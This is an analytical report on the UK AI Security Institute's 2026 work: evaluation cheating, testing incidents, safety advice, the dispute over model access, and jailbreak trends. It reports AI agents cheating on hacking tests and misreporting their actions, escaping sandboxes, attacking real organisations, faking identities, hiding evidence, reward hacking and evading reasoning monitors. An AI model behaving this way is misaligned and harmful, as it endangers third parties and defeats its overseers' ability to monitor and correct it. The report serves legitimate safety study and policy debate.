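A model that is good at hacking can cause harm even when nobody is trying to misuse it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke the rules of hacking tests, and some attacked real organisations. AISI studied this behaviour, failed to prevent it in its own tests, and by October was advising developers on the risks that arise during training. By then the companies had changed much of their practice.

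### Cheating on hacking tests

In AISI's hacking tests, a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Each task has rules about what the model may attack and how. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July 2026, reports how often models broke these rules to take a shortcut to the goal. AISI called this cheating whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

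Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A separate language model read the record of each run, including the reasoning and the actions, and flagged any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases that people had found by hand. The monitor could still miss some cheating, so the rates are minimum estimates. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the results for five models with 475 runs each:

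| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

With 475 runs, a rate of about 12% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be chance. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its monitor may have missed more cheating by those two.

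Common shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that weren't part of the task. More capable models didn't cheat more often. AISI concluded that how developers train a model substantially affects cheating, which suggests that they could reduce it.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Their answers didn't reliably mention the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, possibly because the model had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning wasn't a dependable guide either, because it often didn't discuss the cheating. Opus 4.7, which decides when to reason, rarely wrote any reasoning for these actions. In some cases a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

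This means that developers who give agents work that is hard to check, such as safety research, can't rely on a model's own account of what it did. AISI thought training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental solution than monitoring them. But it warned that this might not be easy, since researchers had already reported such behaviour more than a year earlier.

Any later change in training would be hard to trace to this study, because OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case on the day AISI published the study.

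### From shortcuts to real targets

OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

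AISI discovered an incident of its own on 28 July. It had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade other people to run malicious code. One agent left messages that later agents found and used. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

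Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would overstep elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also turned off the developers' hacking filters and given the agents internet access without telling them what they mustn't do with it. In some runs, faulty instructions made the agent think there was no permitted way to solve the task. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

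Anthropic still learned more about its model from the incident. In AISI's test, Claude tried to hide evidence and to work with other agents, while Anthropic found no sign of either in its own four cases.

Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools were. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because the report embarrassed AISI too. GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this happened, also confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

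AISI should have been better prepared. In April, it had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it. Its July study had described a model that was given a task made impossible by accident and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. AISI admitted that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

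AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. Nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself, so AISI relied on its general security monitoring, which eventually detected unusual data leaving its systems. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, responded that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

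### The pause, and AISI's standing as an adviser

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before it restarted them:

- Staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and could limit it more precisely.
- New monitoring would watch each test as it ran, and could flag or block an agent that exceeded its task.
- Test designers would assume that a capable model might overstep, limit the possible damage in advance, and check that every task had a permitted solution.

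On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with help from the NCSC. AISI could then resume most of its testing, though it described this as only the first phase of the work.

During the pause, a developer gave safety advice to testers like AISI. On 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) asked every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to several practices. Testers should normally block internet access, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, state what the model may and may not do, and monitor it continuously.

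These practices overlap heavily with AISI's three changes, but AISI had announced its plans almost four weeks earlier. Anthropic had mentioned monitoring and clearer instructions in July, before AISI's report. The two organisations probably learned the same lessons from similar failures, so there is little reason to think either learned them from the other.

The incident weakened AISI's authority on containment because AISI had made some of the same mistakes as the companies it advises. Country News treated it as a sign that safeguards in agent testing are generally lax. But AISI published a detailed account of its errors within about a week. Other testers can learn more from this account than from general advice, and it makes AISI's other findings a little easier to trust.

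AISI's wider reputation seems to have survived. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called its work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri considered the institute "highly effective". The greater threat to its influence was probably the loss of early access to new models, which Kelly reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

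### The October advice

On 12 October, AISI extended its advice from testing models to developing them. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to oversee it and manage its risks. AISI is particularly concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

The summer's incidents support this. Most government testing is meant to find what could go wrong once customers have a model, but these agents caused trouble during tests, often before the public could use them. AISI had already concluded from its own incident that harm could come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people misusing public models. A check shortly before release would come too late to prevent harm during research.

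In its paper, AISI sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and explains how it hopes to develop them with companies and other experts, including its American counterpart. Agreed practices could later form the basis for formal standards. In August, AISI had already advised other evaluators to adopt its changes to internet access, monitoring and test design.

AISI stresses that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It has no power to do so anyway, but by saying this it also assures companies that they can discuss their problems with it without helping it write rules against them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

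Some of those calls come from Parliament. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister after the Hugging Face incident. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks whether companies' voluntary commitments are still sufficient. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's approach. One was a lack of controls on training, containment, and companies' internal use of models before release. AISI hopes to address much the same problem through voluntary practice, but the committee suggested that Britain might need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

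Voluntary advice is useful while the technology is changing quickly, because AISI could revise a recommended practice in weeks, whereas a law might require a method that no longer works. But companies are most likely to follow advice that does little harm to their business. A company would have a strong reason to ignore a recommendation to stop an expensive training run while a rival continued, and AISI could only try to persuade the company to follow it.

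The advice also came partly from government policy. On 22 September the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely, and AISI presented its paper as part of that effort. On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. His office published the four-page letter the next day (AISI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), ten minutes after releasing a statement in which he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Unlike AISI, Burnham can propose laws, so advice to him could eventually affect developers more than advice to the companies themselves.

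### Advice on monitoring

On 2 December, AISI published an introduction to monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions in time for software or a person to intervene. But many of the techniques are new, and researchers don't understand their limits well. Some of the most useful may work less well as AI develops.

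The cheating study is evidence for this concern, since models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Anthropic found another weakness when it tested its monitors on records of its own incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 published malicious code that 15 real systems installed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to treat the incident as causing no real harm. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

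Developers can also damage this source of evidence by rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because the model may then learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries not to do this, but discovered by spring 2026 that it had done so accidentally in a fraction of its training runs. It then added technical protections. AISI's primer came out months later, so it can't have caused that change, but other developers could still use the advice.

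### Changes at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the dates of many of its changes and its reasons for them, so it is possible to compare them with AISI's work:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | Undid three days of training on Mythos Preview | The model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task |
| April | Stopped changing its training tasks for about a month | Flawed tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them |
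| 23 July | Stopped all hacking tests | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure found signs that Claude had reached the internet |
| August | Paused higher-risk training tasks, added monitoring and set rules for outside testers | Its own incidents and AISI's |

The changes in February and April affected how Anthropic builds its models the most, and both came before AISI's cheating study. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to earn rewards by cheating, which is called reward hacking. In February, Mythos Preview was adding too many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks because they were broken, allowed reward hacking or had other problems, and restored them only once they were fixed.

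The August changes are harder to attribute. Anthropic paused some training tasks for several weeks while it built a system to detect models trying to escape, and a few high-risk tasks were still on hold at the end of the month. It cited AISI's incident as well as its own, but it had stopped its hacking tests five days before AISI noticed a problem. AISI's incident probably made the changes more urgent, and may have helped persuade Anthropic to set rules for outside testers, since it was another case of a test going wrong outside the company.

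Anthropic says it moved 150 product engineers to security work as part of an effort that began in April, and that most teams had met their goals by early summer. IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, however, gives the impression that the move was among the company's responses to the incidents.

AISI's clearest contribution was to Anthropic's research on the causes of such behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating, then tested it in simulations based partly on AISI's incident. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much in the same simulations. This suggests that flawed training tasks can cause dangerous behaviour well beyond those tasks, although Anthropic doesn't believe such tasks are the only cause.

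The research is also relevant to AISI's view that training is a better solution than monitoring. In September, Anthropic reported tests that recreated parts of the real incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thought changes to its training tasks had probably reduced the biased reasoning behind such behaviour. But the newer models always said they thought the situation was simulated, which it was, so they might act differently in a real situation.

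Anthropic has since added tests of this kind to its checks before release, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. AISI had described the effect of an impossible task in July, but Anthropic based its new tests on failures in its own evaluations, and would probably have added them without AISI. In July the company had mostly blamed those failures on the faulty set-up, but by September it thought the models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that seemed to justify continuing.

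### OpenAI's safety documents

OpenAI's main published change came on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour.

OpenAI ultimately wants these documents to become safety cases, detailed arguments about risk that are backed by evidence. Other safety-critical industries already use them, but OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It is still working on a framework, so what it said in September was more a description of how it should work than evidence that it already worked that way.

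AISI began planning research on safety cases for AI in August 2024. It later published templates and examples, and its definition of a safety case covered training as well as the use of finished models. This work could plausibly have made the idea more familiar to OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI presents safety cases as a method from other industries, and the behaviour of its own agents was an obvious reason to want more evidence before continuing a training run.

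OpenAI had already paused some work on its models in response to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and introduced tools to alert its safety staff to misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic considered their reinforcement learning tasks a source of the problem. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in after the breach, thought the agents had been trying to get a high score rather than pursuing a long-term plan of their own.

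On the day OpenAI published its guidelines, AISI reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mythos 5 had attempted the same kind of attack in July, in an incident that embarrassed AISI, and AISI could now measure that behaviour. If OpenAI's next model does much better on this test, and the company says it used AISI's results in training, that would be good evidence that AISI influenced how the model was built.

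### A delay without an incident

Anthropic went further in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

A company has some reason to present a delay as foresight rather than a response to failure, and Anthropic had been discussing a slower pace since its summer incidents. But even if those incidents influenced the decision, the influence would have come mainly from Anthropic's own experience. AISI's October advice may have added to the case for waiting, but there is no public evidence that it did.

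## The 2026 dispute over British access to unreleased models

AISI can advise any developer, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer shares it. In September 2026 AISI lost some of its access to unreleased models. Anthropic released a powerful model without giving it to AISI first, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The administration reportedly backed down in October.

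### Which models AISI missed

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't let AISI test the model before release, although it gave access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

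Anthropic had announced that only "a set of US organisations" could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to "collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. That was probably true, but it didn't explain why Anthropic had not submitted the model. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered to have a "critical" level of hacking ability.

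On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House's request, made by the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

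| Model | Release date in 2026 | AISI's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | AISI tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Apparently none |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none, but OpenAI didn't comment |

The evidence that AISI lacked access is strongest for Mythos 5.1, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it. For Opus 5.5, Kelly wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside organisations that tested the model before release, but not AISI, though the list may be incomplete. The evidence is weaker for Sol and Luna, because the press reports describe what the White House asked OpenAI to do rather than what OpenAI did.

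### What AISI loses without early access

AISI could still test much of this technology after release. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public with stronger safeguards. Opus 5.5 was also public from launch, and it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test Anthropic reported.

As an ordinary customer, AISI would get the model with its filters on. It could find out how hard the filters were to beat, but it would struggle to measure what the model could do without them. It also wouldn't get the classifier scores, design documents or lists of known weaknesses that had helped it attack Anthropic's earlier filters.

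When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in the public product, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, which makes those safeguards more important. Anthropic said it had temporarily set them to allow a wider margin of safety and had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This would be more reassuring if AISI had also looked for one, since AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6.

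METR did test Opus 5.5 before release. It had access for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research (METR, 2026). METR didn't assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

AISI can still report a flaw after release, but by then attackers have the model too. If AISI can't study the model at all, it can't find flaws to report.

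AISI could also use the gap in access to measure its own influence. It could attack the public safeguards of Opus 5.5 and of a similar Claude model that it had tested before release, spending the same amount of time on each. If Opus 5.5 were much easier to break, that would suggest early testing had helped, although other differences between the models might also explain the result.

### Why the White House objected

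A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the companies were American, and the White House had applied the same policy to each new frontier model, according to Stan.

The security concern is reasonable, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage before anyone repairs them. But it justifies delaying a public release better than it justifies excluding an ally's testers. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to the public on 22 September, so keeping it from AISI until then added little time for repairs.

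AISI's tests of Astra are also hard to reconcile with a policy that covered every new frontier model. US agencies may have finished with Astra before AISI started, which would have satisfied the White House, or the administration may have applied its policy less consistently than the official suggested. AISI's testing incident in the summer could have made American officials more cautious, but it isn't among the reasons Politico reported.

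The White House asked only for the US to review models first, but that review could take up all the time before a launch. AISI would then be unable to test the model before release, even though no one had refused it access. CAISI may need longer than AISI to do the same tests because it is much smaller, although other US agencies also take part.

Delays to British testing could hurt American companies too. AISI has found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then fixed. Excluding AISI protects American systems from a small risk of leaks but may leave more flaws in them.

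### American measures on access and incidents

In the months before the request, the US government took more control over who could use new models. In June its export controls barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Soon afterwards, a British parliamentary committee warned that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). In mid-July, Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

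The June executive order on advanced AI gave the US government a voluntary route to early access. Another US measure in 2026 was a clearinghouse for handling the software flaws that AI models find. They help explain why the White House wanted access first. If a new model can uncover many flaws at once, early access gives the government a head start on getting them repaired.

On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, suggested that his position was changing. The story didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

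AISI could benefit from these measures if the US government shared what it learned. But the measures were designed to inform American officials and don't give AISI a right to any model or incident report.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. AISI would again be able to test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for the UK.

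There is little public evidence for the reversal. Reuters asked the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic for comment and got no immediate reply. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept the Telegraph's account and say that AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap is 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

The reversal also allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to. AISI still needs each company's consent, and it now knows that the White House can persuade a company to withhold it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the administration promised not to repeat the request.

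Narayan planned to say in a speech the next day that leading AI companies must strengthen their security and couldn't be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, that would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The changes wouldn't have prevented the September dispute, because they don't require AI developers to share models with AISI.

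### The case for legal powers

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists the lack of legal powers over access to models as one of ten gaps. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

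The September dispute is a clear example of the access problem. Companies also don't have to wait for AISI's verdict before releasing a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could check the final fixes. That may have been the right decision, but AISI had no way to delay the release for another test.

The committee thinks government, accountable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks are acceptable. At present a company decides how much risk its own product may pose to other people, and it profits from releasing it early. AISI can tell the company it disagrees but can't overrule the company's decision.

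A right to see models would therefore solve only part of the problem. If AISI found a dangerous flaw, it still could not make the company repair it. The committee also identified a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, of safety evidence before release, and of powers to restrict or halt a model's use.

Its remedy is a separate regulator, which would let AISI remain a research body. Developers might be less willing to show AISI their weaknesses if its staff could also punish them. American aviation has a similar division, in which pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA rather than to the regulator that licenses them. The hard part would be deciding what AISI must tell the regulator, because developers would treat AISI as part of the regulator if it passed on everything, while the regulator would have to repeat much of AISI's work if it passed on nothing.

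Other members of Parliament had already called for stronger powers. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights argued for a new oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had also proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The bill goes much further than a right to test models, but it wouldn't stop an American company from developing such a system in the United States.

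### The case for voluntary cooperation

Voluntary cooperation has given AISI access that might be hard to require by law, such as access to Anthropic's unprotected models and OpenAI's custom configurations. Both companies hoped to repair flaws before attackers found them, so they wanted the testers to succeed.

A law would have to define what developers must hand over. If it required access to every frontier model two weeks before release, a company could comply by providing the standard version with its filters on and answering no questions. Legislators could also require unprotected versions and internal documents, but they couldn't easily require an engineer to mention a worrying result that nobody had asked about.

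The threat of penalties could also make companies less candid. After the summer's testing incident, AISI and Anthropic each investigated what Mythos 5 had done and published their findings on the same day in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the records of all nine runs in which the model exceeded its task. If a regulator had been considering a fine, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised the company to publish as little as possible and might have discouraged staff from writing down their concerns.

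Britain would also find it hard to enforce such a law against foreign companies. The committee acknowledges that the most advanced models mostly come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has more influence over it, but its parent company is American. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch late in Britain or not at all, leaving British businesses and hospitals without a useful product that was available elsewhere.

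British legal powers to require access might have achieved little in September because the main obstacle appears to have been the US government. If British law had required Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1 and the White House had asked it not to, Anthropic would probably have followed the White House, which had already used export controls against it that summer. Narayan's lobbying reportedly restored access within weeks, whereas a new law could take a year or more and might have provoked a longer dispute.

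These are strong arguments against relying on compulsion for everything, but they are a weaker defence of the present system, because companies are most open when openness suits them. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before senior MPs on 30 November. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, complained to him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham didn't address the redactions in his reply, but said that leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

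Britain could also combine the two approaches. A law could require companies to report serious incidents and provide a minimum level of access, while AISI continued to negotiate for more. Companies might then start to treat the legal minimum as the normal amount. Burnham offered a possible middle course that day when he proposed four international principles. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. He called the principles the start of a conversation, and he doesn't promise a law to enforce them in the transcript.

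Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British companies that test AI, advise the government on what to require when it buys AI for critical services, and develop ways to verify what AI systems and agents have done. AISI could do most of this with public models. This work would make another loss of access less damaging, but AISI would still lose the chance to find flaws before release.

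### What European law can compel

The European Union already has the kind of power AISI lacks. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the company complies with the law, if the company's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

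The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law covers foreign companies that put their models on the European market. That market has about 450 million people, more than six times as many as Britain, so a company would lose much more by staying out of it than by staying out of Britain.

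The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 to evaluate a model. The power could be useful even if it hasn't been used, because the Commission would normally ask for documents first, and the threat of an evaluation might persuade a company to provide better ones.

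A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious and widespread enough to affect the EU as a whole. Companies that sign it agree to give the Commission a report on such a model by the time they release it, to report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, to have qualified outside testers examine the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

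The code encourages outside testing but doesn't guarantee a role for any government institute. A company can choose testers such as METR, which may be highly skilled but have no access to secret intelligence about weapons or hostile hackers. The Commission also has much less experience than AISI in attacking safeguards. It can hire experts, but it would have to compete with AI companies that pay much more.

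European law might not have secured early access in September either. The Commission's powers apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The Commission could have examined Fable 5.1, the public version, but AISI could already do that as a customer. To secure early access, a British law would have to cover models before their developers offered them to anyone in Britain, when Britain has the least power to enforce it.

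## Whether safeguards have improved across the industry

Early access for AISI is worth arguing over only if its testing makes safeguards stronger, and accounts from two or three companies can't show whether it does. The broadest evidence is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI measured their abilities with automatically marked questions, long written tasks, simulated computer networks and studies of how people used them. Its experts tested the safeguards by posing as attackers.

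AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

### From minutes to hours

Some safeguards had still become much harder to beat. AISI timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems tested six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because a public attack still worked. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

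The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a change "between model generations". That goes further than the evidence. AISI didn't name the two systems or say that the same company had made both, and companies differ a lot at any given time. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI attacks safeguards, gave more figures that month in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025):

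| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems tested six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful subjects and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

If the companies behind the two systems in the first row differed as much as those in the second, the choice of company could account for a factor of ten, leaving a factor of only about four for change over time. AISI may well have compared two models from one company, but readers can't check this.

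The third row shows that progress was narrow. Companies had added monitoring for biology that didn't cover other subjects. AISI also suggests that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend. Even within one subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

Models didn't become much safer just by becoming more capable. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, and the models' general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted the attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

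### What the time measures

Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. The metric is rough partly because it depends on the testers as well as the safeguard.

Suppose AISI's testers need two hours to break a safeguard. A year later the company has made it six times as hard to break, but the testers have learned new methods and work three times as fast:

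| | Old safeguard | New safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's testers | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| This year's testers | 40 minutes | 4 hours |

In this example, AISI would report that the time had doubled from two hours to four, although the safeguard was six times as hard to break, because its testers had become three times as fast. If they had become six times as fast, the time wouldn't have changed. AISI could separate the two effects by having its current testers attack the old safeguard again, provided that the developer had kept a copy and the testers didn't reuse their earlier attack. They would need 40 minutes for the old safeguard and four hours for the new one, which gives the correct factor of six.

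The company's engineers need that factor of six to judge their own work, but the doubling may be more useful to everyone else, because criminals learn new methods too. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time the defenders made progress. If so, testers with the skills they had six months earlier would have found the second system in AISI's comparison more than 40 times as hard to break.

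The measure can also exaggerate progress. One public attack broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, so blocking that attack alone might have raised the time to hours. AISI also timed only the search for the first working jailbreak, not how quickly other people could use it once someone shared it.

The number of hours experts need to find an attack is a poor guide to the danger from amateurs, who would need much longer and might not be able to use the model's answers. This measure will also become less informative as attacks become more automated, since an expert may spend little time on an attack that uses a lot of computing power.

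### Results from 2026

AISI planned to publish regular editions of its trends report, but by late October 2026 it had not announced a second one on its blog. Evidence since the first edition comes from separate tests. AISI reported in February that its automated attack had beaten Anthropic's filters, and it later found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, often within hours.

Those hours may be a sign of progress, since Davies's team had needed only about 10 minutes for subjects other than biology in one 2025 model. Companies may have begun to defend against hacking as seriously as they did against biological misuse. But the comparison is uncertain, because Davies didn't name the 2025 model or say whether the other subjects included hacking.

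Safeguards on open-weight models have improved much less. They hardly interfered when AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for hacking ability. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI easily overcame the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. Because safeguards interfered so little, this lag reflects the models' ability.

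This lag limits what the safeguards on closed models can achieve. Even if a company's filters blocked every hacking request, a criminal might get similar help from an open-weight model a few months later. The delay still helps if defenders use it to repair their systems. AISI warned that the lag might change, because it was unclear whether open-weight models would match the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

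Cheaper models make the problem worse. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

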